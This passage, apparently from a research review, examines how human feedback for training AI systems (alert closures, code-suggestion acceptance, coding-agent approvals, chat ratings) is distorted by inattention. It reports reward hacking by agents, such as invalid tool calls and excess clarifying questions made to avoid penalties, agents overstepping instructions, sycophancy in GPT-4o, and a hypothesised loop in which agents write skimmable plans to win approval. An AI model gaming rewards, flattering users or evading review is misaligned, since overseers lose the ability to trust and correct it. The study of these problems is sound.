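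Chen and colleagues are right that some disagreement reflects local policy, and a centre that treated all of it as noise might train a system to ignore the needs of particular clients. A centre could separate policy from fatigue by showing analysts some of their earlier alerts again when they are rested and have time. Analysts should usually close an alert again if they first closed it because of a policy, but should often change their mind if they had been too tired to look. Asking for reasons would be quicker, but Moosmann and colleagues' results suggest that many of the reasons would be wrong.

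### Language models tested against known attacks

A language model can investigate an alert without learning from past closures, so it doesn't pick up analysts' habits from those labels. *CORTEX* (2025) describes AACT as imitating analysts and instead proposes a group of language-model agents that look up evidence before deciding.

Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, replayed recordings of a four-day attack on a test network to test agents that investigate security alerts. The recordings include a list of what the attacker did, so the correct answer for each alert doesn't depend on an analyst's decision. Of the 1,247 alerts in the test, 225 belonged to the attack. Each agent saw one alert and had to decide what else to look up.

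Five common ways of organising the investigation, all using GPT-4.1 from April 2025, missed between 40% and 70% of the attack alerts. Many of the misses came from searches that found nothing. One method dismissed 99% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, compared with 30% when at least one search returned something. An empty search may only mean that the agent searched in the wrong place. Fatigue didn't cause this mistake, so replacing analysts with software doesn't by itself prevent alerts from being closed on too little evidence.

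Asking the model to review its own answers made its decisions worse. In one method, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong. Tsegai and colleagues therefore built AIDA, which divides the work between several agents. One gathers evidence through a helper and commits to a decision, another challenges the decision without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a judge decides whether the evidence is good enough. AIDA requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. It missed 3.1% of attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts.

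This is a large improvement over the other five methods, but the test was easier than it looks because two rules about web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Escalating only the alerts from those two rules would have missed 2.2% of attack alerts with no false alarms, which is better than AIDA. This pattern wasn't available to the agents in advance, but a system like AACT could have learned it from a few correct labels. The test therefore gives little evidence of how well AIDA handles categories that mix attacks with harmless activity, where careless closures do the most damage. Nearly all the attack alerts also came from scanning for weaknesses, and a real centre might reasonably close some of these as failed attempts.

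Turcotte and colleagues tested AACT on a much larger set of alerts from the same family of recordings. It missed 9% of attack alerts, compared with 12% for a simple rule based on how often each category had been malicious. The two tests used different alerts, so the 9% isn't comparable with AIDA's 3.1%. AACT learned from simulated analysts who labelled every alert correctly within 16 minutes, so the result shows how well it works with perfect labels. The live trial used real labels but had no independent answers to check them against. To get both realistic labels and known answers, researchers could repeat the test with simulated analysts who ignore most alerts in some categories, and measure how many more attacks AACT misses.

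A centre can also use a language model to gather evidence and leave the decision to analysts. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes research inside a security centre where analysts spent much of their time collecting the same kinds of records from several systems. The researchers built an assistant that collects the records and drafts a report, and experienced analysts used it for four months. Analysts who read the evidence no longer have to choose between a slow search and a guess, so their decisions should make better training labels. But if they get used to approving the draft unread, the labels will reflect the assistant's draft instead of the analysts' judgment.

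## Code completion: rewarding the accepted suggestion

Programmers sometimes accept suggested code before they have read it properly, whereas analysts who don't examine an alert usually close it. Companies have often judged code-completion tools by their acceptance rate, the number of accepted suggestions divided by the number shown, so an unexamined suggestion can count as a success.

### What the editor records

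An inline suggestion is code that appears in grey at the cursor when the programmer pauses. It may finish the current line or fill in a whole function. Pressing Tab accepts it and pressing Escape dismisses it, but many programmers do neither and keep typing, which makes the grey text disappear. *Grounded Copilot* (Barke, James and Polikarpova, 2022) reports on 20 people using GitHub Copilot, a popular completion tool, and finds that they worked in two ways. When they knew what they wanted to write, they glanced at a suggestion and quickly accepted it or typed on. When they were unsure how to proceed, they compared suggestions slowly and often ran the code to check it.

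When a programmer ignores a suggestion and keeps typing, their reaction is hard to interpret. In *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026), de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues at the software company JetBrains treat ignored suggestions in two ways. When they train models to decide which suggestions to show, they count an ignored suggestion as rejected. When they measure annoyance, they count only explicit cancellations, such as pressing Escape or clicking elsewhere, because these are more likely to come from a frustrated user.

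The acceptance rate also depends on what counts as acceptance. Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, built a completion tool called Clover and gave it to 55 programming students for a lab exercise. The average student accepted 18 suggestions without editing them right away, pressed Tab on another 18 but edited them right away, and ignored 36. The acceptance rate is about 25% if the suggestions edited right away are excluded and about 50% if they are included. Thirty-four students also typed out at least one suggestion letter by letter instead of pressing Tab. Clover counts this as acceptance, but RLinf's rule would count it as a rejection, as it does any edit other than pressing Tab.

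### Accepting first and reading later

In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) asked 21 programmers what they were doing when they accepted or rejected code. Each programmer spent at most about 20 minutes on a task with the August 2022 version of Copilot. Immediately afterwards, they watched a recording of their screen and labelled each stretch of it with one of 12 activities. They had accepted 34% of the 1,024 suggestions Copilot showed them, but the rate varied greatly with the activity.

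| What the programmer was doing while the suggestion was on screen | Suggestions accepted |
|---|---|
| Putting off thinking about the suggestion | 98% |
| Checking the suggestion | 80% |
| Thinking about new code to write | 12% |
| Writing a comment or code to prompt a suggestion | 11% |
| Writing new code | 7% |

The 98% figure was bound to be close to 100%, because the researchers defined "deferring thought" as accepting a suggestion without fully checking it and planning to check it afterwards. The editing rates are more informative. Programmers later edited 53% of the suggestions they had accepted this way, compared with 18% of those they had checked before accepting.

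Programmers sometimes accepted a suggestion before judging it, partly because accepted code appears in colour, which is easier to read than grey text. Copilot also often offered a function one line at a time, and programmers couldn't judge a line until they had seen the rest of the function. Deferred suggestions were not significantly longer than the others.

In the acceptance model, the default action depends on what the programmer is doing. Someone busy thinking about new code will reject most suggestions, however good they are, while someone who wants to see where the code is going will accept nearly anything. A model trained on these responses could usefully learn to withhold suggestions at bad moments, but it could also learn to offer unfinished fragments that people accept just to see what follows. Programmers in the study didn't need to be tired to defer judgment in this way. The study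 recorded only 61 cases of deferral, so it can't show how often this happens in everyday work.

### Evenings, weekends and habits

Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues at GitHub (2022), in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, found that Copilot users in the United States accepted 21.2% of suggestions during weekday working hours, 23% on weekday evenings and nights, and 23.5% at weekends. The pattern was too regular to be due to chance. People might accept more suggestions when they are relaxed, or different people might be coding outside working hours, perhaps on personal projects that are easier to suggest code for.

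To separate the two explanations, the researchers used a regression to predict acceptance from how concentrated each user's coding was on weekdays, whether the day was a weekday, and how usual that kind of day was for the user. The acceptance rate was about 3.5 percentage points lower for users whose coding was most concentrated on weekdays than for those whose coding was least concentrated on them. Whether the day was a weekday made a difference of only 0.4 points, while coding on one's usual kind of day raised acceptance by about 2 points. The results were nearly the same when the researchers compared working hours with other hours, and whether a user was coding during working hours had no detectable effect.

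Differences between users therefore explain most of the gap. A person who normally works office hours accepts fewer suggestions when coding in the evening, whereas we would expect more if relaxed or tired people pressed Tab more freely. Fatigue could still have an effect, because time of day is a poor measure of how tired someone is, and an unusual late session may involve unusually difficult code.

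In *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied about 66,000 suggestions shown to 113 developers at a large technology company. Accepted and rejected suggestions differed in how often the developer had accepted suggestions before, but not meaningfully in the time of day or whether it was a workday. A model given the recent history of the developer and the project, plus the editor version, predicted whether the developer would accept a suggestion with 92% accuracy on a test set balanced between acceptances and rejections.

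That model used no information about the code on the screen, except that the editor's version partly reflects which model wrote it. Like the hospital model whose inputs included the prescribing physician, it mostly predicts habits. Jiang and colleagues propose hiding the suggestions it predicts developers will reject. A developer who rejects most suggestions would then see few of them, and some of the hidden ones would be good.

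Planted errors measure attention more directly. Clover sometimes suggested a line that was deliberately wrong for the task, such as one that counts down where the program should count up. Hutchison and colleagues had not warned the students about these errors. The share of them that students accept is an estimate of (1 − e)d, the rate of careless acceptance in the acceptance model.

Students who pressed Tab on a larger share of suggestions also tended to accept more of the planted errors, with a correlation of 0.73. Part of that correlation is automatic because accepted errors count in both rates. Waiting longer before responding was weakly associated with accepting fewer errors (−0.26). The study involved beginners working on one exercise, and it didn't measure tiredness. Planting harmless errors at the start and end of professional programmers' working days would be a much better test of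 fatigue than comparing acceptance rates by time of day.

### When a suggestion is worth showing

Even good suggestions take time to read, so a tool needs to show only those worth the interruption. Mozannar and three colleagues, who had also worked together on the 2022 study, later framed this choice in terms of how much time a suggestion saves.

A simple version of the rule goes as follows. Suppose the programmer would need w seconds to write the code alone and needs v seconds to read a suggestion. With probability p the programmer accepts it, and then spends another f seconds checking and fixing it. Otherwise the programmer writes the code from scratch. On average:

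time with the suggestion = v + p·f + (1 − p)·w

This is less than w, the time without the suggestion, when:

p > v/(w − f)

Suppose a programmer takes 4 seconds to read a suggestion, 30 seconds to write the code by hand and 10 seconds to fix a suggestion after accepting it. Accepting saves 20 seconds of writing time, so the tool should show the suggestion when the chance of acceptance is above 4/20, or 20%.

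A tool that times programmers only until they press Tab will interrupt them too often, because it misses the time they spend checking suggestions after accepting them. In the 2022 sessions, programmers seemed to spend an average of 3 seconds on each suggestion they deferred, but the average rose to 15 seconds when the researchers included checks made after acceptance. Adding the 12-second difference to f in the example raises the threshold from 20% to 50%.

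De Moor and colleagues report that the four researchers' system could avoid generating 13% of suggestions and hide a quarter of those it did generate. Programmers would have rejected 95% of the suggestions it filtered out. Copilot already had a simpler filter in 2022. Jackson and colleagues report that an outside programmer found a formula with 11 inputs in Copilot's software, and that Copilot skipped any suggestion the formula scored below 15%. One of the inputs was whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion.

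The four researchers also found that using acceptance as the reward for choosing suggestions can lower their quality. Predicting acceptance may work well for deciding when to interrupt but poorly for deciding what to suggest, because people may accept an obvious line or a fragment more readily than a useful block of code that takes effort to check.

Hidden suggestions, like the hospital's hidden vaccine reminders, leave gaps in the data for training the next filter. To fill these gaps, JetBrains switches its filters off for some users. This makes the tool noticeably worse for those users, which limits how much data the company can collect.

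### How the acceptance rate can mislead

Hiding suggestions can raise the acceptance rate even when some of the hidden ones were useful. Suppose a tool shows 100 suggestions and programmers accept 30. A stricter version hides 25 of them, including five that programmers would have accepted. They now accept 25 out of 75, so the rate rises from 30% to 33% while the number of accepted suggestions falls by a sixth.

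The stricter version may still be better. It spares programmers 20 unwanted suggestions, and under Cursor's illustrative weights the total reward rises from 5 to 6.25. The acceptance rate alone can't show whether the tradeoff was worthwhile. It would rise further if the tool became even stricter, reaching 100% for a tool that made one suggestion a day and always had it accepted.

Ziegler and colleagues warn that a tool can also raise its acceptance rate by splitting each suggestion in half and offering the second half only after the programmer accepts the first. Suppose programmers accept 30 of 100 whole suggestions. If they accept both halves of those 30 and reject the first half of the other 70, they accept 60 out of 130. The rate rises from 30% to 46%, although the tool has contributed the same code.

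Companies' published figures show why the number of suggestions matters. The table compares Cursor's September 2025 model with three 2025 releases of GitHub's next-edit model, which proposes changes to existing code as well as additions at the cursor. Each row gives changes from the previous version. The last column multiplies the first two and assumes that both versions had equally many chances to make a suggestion. A dash means the company gave no figure.

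| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Rate at which users hid suggestions | Number of accepted suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, September | −21% | +28% | – | +1% |
| GitHub, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | −17.5% | +30% |
| GitHub, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | −20.0% | 0% |
| GitHub, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −25.6% | −4.5% |

GitHub's largest rise in acceptance rate came with its November release, the only one in the table for which the number of accepted suggestions probably fell. The April release had the smallest rise in rate but the largest gain in accepted suggestions. Developers had complained of too many suggestions before the May release, so they may well have wanted to see fewer.

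JetBrains measured both effects in live tests. Its filters raised the acceptance rate by 33–48% in three programming languages, while the share of code that came from completions fell by 10–14%. The groups were small, so the falls could be due to chance. In a larger test with about 3,500 users, a model that controls when suggestions are generated raised the acceptance rate by 2.7% and lowered the share of code that came from completions by 2.4%, and both changes were statistically significant.

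The acceptance rate has a reasonable defence. Ziegler and colleagues matched survey answers from about 2,000 Copilot users with the users' logs and found that the acceptance rate predicted how productive people felt better than any other measure. The share of accepted suggestions that stayed unchanged for ten minutes didn't predict felt productivity at all. The researchers argue that code can be a useful template even if the programmer rewrites it.

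However, the correlation with acceptance was only 0.24, so acceptance explained about 6% of the variation in how productive developers felt. Developers can also misjudge their own productivity. De Moor and colleagues cite a trial of early-2025 tools in which experienced developers thought AI had made them 20% faster when they had taken about 20% longer.

### How GitHub changed its measures

GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company optimised the original Copilot for the highest acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It therefore added other measures, including the number of characters that programmers accept and keep. On this measure, a long suggestion scores higher than a short one, deleted text doesn't count, and splitting a suggestion in two doesn't raise the score.

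GitHub also began testing models on code from real projects with good automated tests. Software inserts the model's suggestion, builds the program and runs the tests. This catches mistakes that a hurried programmer might miss, such as "dataet" in place of "dataset". Because working code isn't always what developers want, a separate language model also rates each suggestion's quality, relevance and helpfulness. GitHub's own developers then try the new model alongside the old one, and the company compares the two with live users.

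These additions didn't remove the risk of reward hacking. An early version trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its outputs, wrote overlong completions with too many comments, which are notes the computer ignores. GitHub doesn't say which part of the reward caused this, but comments make a completion longer and normally can't make a test fail. The company added a penalty for unnecessary comments. The finished model increased accepted-and-retained characters by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. Both figures measure what programmers did with the code, and GitHub didn't report whether the code had fewer bugs.

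GitHub first trained its next-edit model on pull requests, the sets of changes that programmers submit for review. The resulting model tended not to edit unfinished code, often did nothing, and performed worse than an ordinary language model. Pull requests contain only the finished changes, without the order in which they were made or the attempts the programmer abandoned. They also contain almost no examples of when to leave code alone. So reviewed code may be a better guide to correctness than a Tab press, but it gives little information about when to suggest an edit. GitHub then recorded volunteers as they edited code, and found that a small, carefully chosen set of recordings worked better than a larger one.

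GitHub later improved the model with rewards from a large language model that grades each suggested edit against written criteria. The criteria cover whether the edit is correct and how easy it is to read on the screen. Staff regularly examine the suggested edits and update the criteria when they find new kinds of unhelpful edit.

A programmer's careless Tab press can't directly affect the grader's reward, which is an advantage over training on acceptance. But GitHub still uses acceptance and hide rates to decide which model to release. It tried nearly thirty candidates in the summer of 2025 before one passed in November. Choosing the best of many candidates by acceptance weakly optimises for acceptance, so some of the problems of training on it could return. The grader can also have blind spots of its own, which more careful programmers wouldn't correct.

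### Is retained code correct?

Mozannar and colleagues recommended counting the suggestions that survive in the code for a period such as ten minutes. This would remove credit for code that programmers accept in order to read and then delete. The average user in Ziegler and colleagues' survey accepted 504 suggestions over four weeks, but only 241 were unchanged ten minutes after being accepted, and 382 had at most moderate edits.

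A mistake also survives if nobody notices it. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) describes a change that Copilot made to a project run by Intel. Copilot replaced a number with a named constant that it never defined, which caused an error when the program ran. The mistake stayed in the project for more than three weeks, so a retention measure taken after ten minutes, or even two weeks, would have counted this code as a success.

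Liu and colleagues ran automatic checkers on about 302,600 commits (saved sets of changes) written by five AI coding assistants. Depending on the assistant, between 7.5% and 14.8% of commits introduced at least one problem, and 22.7% of the problems they tracked were still in the latest version of the project. Most were less serious than the missing constant, since about 89% were "code smells", which make code harder to maintain but don't necessarily make it fail. Programmers had presumably also had little time to fix the newest problems. So the figures show that problems often survive, but they don't measure what share of retained code is wrong.

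*Comment Traps* (2025) reports that Copilot and Cursor tend to copy defects from code that someone has disabled by turning it into a comment. The computer ignores the original but runs the copy. These defects are especially easy to keep because a programmer who trusts the tool may not think to check for a fault that came from inactive code.

Rewarding retention can also penalise good code if every later change counts as a failure. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, followed about 649,000 lines that humans and AI agents had added to 215 open-source projects. When someone later changed the agents' code, only 35.6% of the changes were bug fixes, close to the 32.5% for human code. Many of the others added features or improved the code.

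The same study found that a file's size and how often people had recently changed it were better predictors of whether agents' code would be modified than the text of the code was. This resembles the problem of position in search results. Code in a busy file gets more attention and more edits, and poor code may survive in a file that people rarely open. Developers could compare suggestions only with others from similar files, but they would still need to check correctness separately.

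The result can also depend on how the data are weighted. When Rahman and colleagues gave every pull request equal weight, people modified agents' code later than human code. The difference was no longer statistically significant when they weighted every line equally, which let a few huge pull requests dominate. A few long suggestions could similarly dominate a count of accepted-and-retained characters.

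Waiting longer would catch more mistakes, but it conflicts with Cursor's rapid training cycle. After three weeks, the model being judged would be at least 250 versions old. Coding agents trained on live user responses would have the same problem. Tests are fast enough to use in every training round, but they only check the behaviour they were written for.

Slow checks on a sample of retained suggestions could still show how often programmers keep code that is wrong. The most useful experiment would train the same model separately on acceptance, retention and test results, then count the defects in the code that programmers keep from each version. GitHub changed several measures together and reported only behaviour, so its results can't show which change made the code more reliable, or whether any did.

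## Coding agents: rewards from live use and approval prompts

A programmer describes a whole task to a coding agent, which reads files, runs commands and edits code until it reports that it has finished. Many programmers never read most of the result, so their reactions reflect only the parts they looked at. The agent's developers can learn from what programmers do with the finished work and from whether they approve the agent's actions along the way.

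### How Cursor trains its agent

In 2026 Cursor extended its method for code completion to its coding agent, Composer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that agents usually train in simulated projects. Software can imitate the user's computer well, but it is much harder to imitate the person who gives the instructions and reacts to the results. Training on real users avoids the need to imitate them.

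As before, Cursor collects users' responses to the current version and trains on them. It then runs the new version through a set of tests, including Cursor's own benchmark, and releases it if nothing has become much worse. The cycle takes about five hours. With a longer cycle, Cursor would be training on responses to older versions, which would make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

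Cursor compared the new version of Composer with the old one on live users. The new version's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, and users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often. These gains are modest, and as with retained completions, they don't establish that the code was correct more often. The new version also responded 10.3% faster, which may have improved users' mood by itself.

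### Two ways of escaping a penalty

Composer learned to exploit two faults in how Cursor calculated rewards. The first involved tool calls, the instructions an agent sends to other software to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to avoid negative rewards by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

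Suppose a success earns 1, a failure earns −1, and Composer would succeed at a hard task 20% of the time. A real attempt earns −0.6 on average, while a broken call carries no penalty. Each penalty makes real attempts less likely, so the model shifts towards broken calls. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls and counting them as failures. In this example, a broken call would then earn −1, making a real attempt the better choice.

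Discarding unclear responses, as Kongsilp did with the simulated customers, is therefore risky if the model can influence which ones the developer discards.

The second fault was that Composer could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking the user to clarify the request, because part of the reward depended on the edits it made. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward discouraged it from asking too often, and the share of responses that contained edits fell steeply. Cursor's staff noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the rate, though they don't describe the change.

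Cursor's completion model also gets zero reward when it suggests nothing. The rule works well there because the programmer can simply keep typing, but when an agent does nothing, the user still needs the job done.

In both cases the model exploited the scoring rules, which is reward hacking, but neither case shows that users were fatigued. The first could have happened even if users were fully attentive, because their reactions to the broken calls never reached the training data. The second happened because the model wasn't penalized for asking a question, however closely the user read it.

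### Are real users harder to fool than a benchmark?

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also harder to get away with, because real users are trying to get something done and will object, while a simulation just gives the cheating model a higher score. Each attempted hack then works like a bug report. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it by definition improves the model.

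This is a good argument about faults that users notice. If an agent breaks a program or asks needless questions, people complain or undo its work, which can reveal a problem that a benchmark might have missed. But users' reactions did not reverse the fall in Composer's edits, and Cursor's staff had to intervene.

The argument fails for faults that users don't look for. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured how often people miss such faults by asking 36 people to complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent wrote correct code. In two more, its code failed the supplied checks, and a comment pointed to the problem. In the other two, the code contained a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the checks. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

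Participants readily found the visible failures but fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the defect in place, they rated their confidence in the solution 4 or 5 out of 5. A system that treated a satisfied user as a sign of success would have rewarded the agent for most of those defects.

The researchers also traced how far each person's checking got.

| How the task ended | Number of tasks |
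|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In one task, the agent had to compute a running total of a member's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose the error, because the total should then be zero, but rerunning the supplied example might not.

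The table doesn't suggest that inattention caused most of the misses. Participants went beyond the required checks in 65 of the 71 tasks, but often didn't know what to test. Skill seemed to matter, since the six beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%. Participants also improved during the session, when tiredness should have made them worse. They fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first half and 51% in the second, though they saw their first-half results in between. The figures depend heavily on the defects chosen, because the share of participants who fixed a defect ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks.

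Cursor expects feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer jobs, because users will judge a complete outcome instead of a single edit. That should help when the outcome is visibly wrong, but less when a defect is silent, because the work still passes its checks and looks finished.

Users may also adopt an agent's opinion as their own. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial in which 50 professional analysts used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, for a statistical analysis. The researchers randomly assigned which option the agent would favour, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. The trial doesn't concern fatigue, but it raises another problem for training. If a developer counts the user's choice as a judgement on the agent's advice, the agent can earn approval for whatever it recommends.

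### How often people approve an agent's actions

Many agents ask permission before they run a command or change a file, which produces many yes-or-no responses. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts and warned of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%.

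Most of the commands were probably safe, so most of the approvals were probably right. Such a high approval rate therefore doesn't prove carelessness, just as a high override rate in a hospital doesn't. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of the individual actions. This suggests that they read plans more closely, but they may also reject a safe plan because they want something different.

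Planted errors give stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect on the computer. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not that the study was about approvals. Only 143 (13.6%) blocked the command.

In the acceptance model, people approve bad outputs at the rate (1 − e)d. If the testers approved everything they didn't examine, and recognised the danger whenever they looked, they examined 13.6% of the planted prompts. But some may have read the command without understanding it. They were also working in a test environment, where a mistake would not have destroyed their own files.

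Testers blocked the planted command about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts. This is the most direct sign of fatigue in the research on coding agents, but it isn't conclusive. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. Testers might also have stopped looking because every earlier prompt had been harmless, a habit that rest would not reverse.

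People can recognise many dangerous commands when they expect them. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed more than 40,000 plays of a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. Players missed about a third of the threats, even though they knew it was a test and about 34% of the commands they saw were threats. In everyday work threats are rare, so people have much less reason to look for them. The miss rate isn't directly comparable with the one in Anthropic's study, which involved different commands and people.

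Experienced users also rely more on automatic approval. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports figures from an earlier Anthropic study. New users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at about 9% of work steps compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, with people no longer checking each step in advance but intervening when something goes wrong. That could be a sensible use of attention, provided they notice the problems.

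By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let at least some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts turned off. Users who turn prompts off produce no approvals, so a log of approvals over-represents people who still tolerate them.

### More code and less human review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and about 196,000 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026 at a software company that had told its staff to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer roughly doubled, but the share that reverted earlier changes did not rise. We might expect that share to rise if tired approval let a lot of bad code through.

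The number of pull requests grew faster than the number of human reviewers, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about as many pull requests as before but approved roughly twice as many without comment. A reviewer may read a pull request carefully and still approve it without comment, so this doesn't prove that reviewers were careless.

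The steady revert rate is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. The agents' code and automated review may have been good enough that losing human scrutiny made little difference. However, somebody has to notice a fault before reverting it, so this measure can miss silent defects, just as users' reactions do. He and colleagues estimate that bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. They can't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones made by AI. In the two weeks after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same project, which is mildly reassuring. The data don't cover outages or how hard the code will be to maintain.

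Public projects show a similar but uneven decline. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects at 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate for those with traces of AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few very active accounts may explain much of it.

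Even when code is recorded as reviewed, a person may not have judged it. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests on GitHub received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews of the rest. When people took part, they were often giving an agent further instructions. A developer who trained an agent on merged or "reviewed" code would treat much of this unexamined work as approved.

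### The loop that might follow

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, predict what could happen if developers train agents on such approvals:

1. People who oversee an agent for a long time become tired or lose track of what it is doing.
2. They approve its plans quickly, as long as the explanations read smoothly.
3. The developer counts these approvals as successes and trains on them.
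4. Training favours confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim.
5. People examine those plans even less, and the cycle repeats.

An agent rewarded for approval could learn to hack that reward by describing its plans in ways that are easy to skim, as could happen with any other output. Suppose 20% of users block a risky step when the agent describes it bluntly, but only 5% block the same step when the description is smooth. If approval earns a reward of 1 and refusal earns 0, the average reward is 0.80 for the blunt description and 0.95 for the smooth one. Training will favour the smooth description, although the action and its risks are identical.

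Some evidence supports separate parts of the loop. Anthropic's testers blocked fewer dangerous commands later in their sessions, and participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study were satisfied with code that contained defects. Composer, an agent trained live in a commercial product, found gaps in its reward. Chat models trained on users' ratings have also learned to deceive the users most likely to reward deception.

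Nobody has shown the whole loop in a deployed agent, where training on approvals makes the agent's plans easier to skim and people then examine them less. Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper with no experiment. Anthropic's articles treat approvals as a safety check and don't describe training on them. The study by He and colleagues looked at a company's output, not the training of an agent. Cursor does train on live responses, but it hasn't published any measure of how closely users examine the work of successive versions of Composer.

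### Which remedies have evidence

Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the overseer catches them. An organisation could respond to a missed error by giving the overseer a break, different work or more training. Anthropic's experiment shows that planted errors can measure attention, but it didn't test whether any of these responses improves later reviews.

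A result from Dissanayake and colleagues suggests that any improvement might be brief. When a silent defect came immediately after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in only 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, so the real difference may be much smaller. If it holds up, an occasional planted error would make people more careful on the next task but not for the rest of the day.

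Another proposal is to monitor how long people spend on reviews. A warning sign would be review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, or that don't rise when the agent's work becomes more complex. The 36-person study gives this some support. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't, though part of the extra time must have gone on the repair itself. Participants who fixed the defect also spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking, so activity would have been a poor measure of their attention. Heart and breathing measurements didn't distinguish the two groups, and eye movements were not a reliable guide.

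Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, which managers could use to judge performance. It could also stop working once people knew about it, because they could wait before clicking "approve". The paper also suggests watching how acceptance rates shift with fatigue, and cites Ancker and colleagues' study of primary care clinicians in support. But in that study, acceptance fell as clinicians received more reminders and more repeated ones, and didn't change measurably with their workload.

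Breaks and shifts are a natural response to the fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment, but none of these studies retested people after a rest, so it is unclear how much of the decline a break would reverse.

Under the proposal to separate roles, whoever approves the work should not benefit from its approval. None of these studies tested this either. He and colleagues' results suggest that having a colleague review the code would not be enough, because the reviewers at that company had not written the code and their comments still became rarer as the load grew. Those reviewers also worked under the company's target for output, so their roles were not fully separate in Mitchell and colleagues' sense. The proposals include removing such targets for people who oversee agents.

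The most directly tested remedy is to reduce the number of decisions people make. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model, called a classifier, reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. In the experiment with planted prompts, it blocked 89% of the commands, and its performance didn't decline over a session. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, auto mode is the default in recent versions for the terminal and the VS Code editor.

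In Anthropic's March tests, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. In most of these misses, it identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as having the user's consent, for example because the user had approved a similar action earlier. One careless approval can therefore make the classifier more likely to allow a later action that the user hasn't agreed to. Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action by hand, and it still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

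## Chat assistants: training on thumbs-up

Giving a chat assistant a thumbs-up only means that the user liked the answer, whereas approving a coding agent's command is supposed to involve checking that it is safe. People often like answers that agree with them, so a model trained on thumbs-up ratings can learn sycophancy, even from users who aren't tired. Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

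### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and brought in more recent data.

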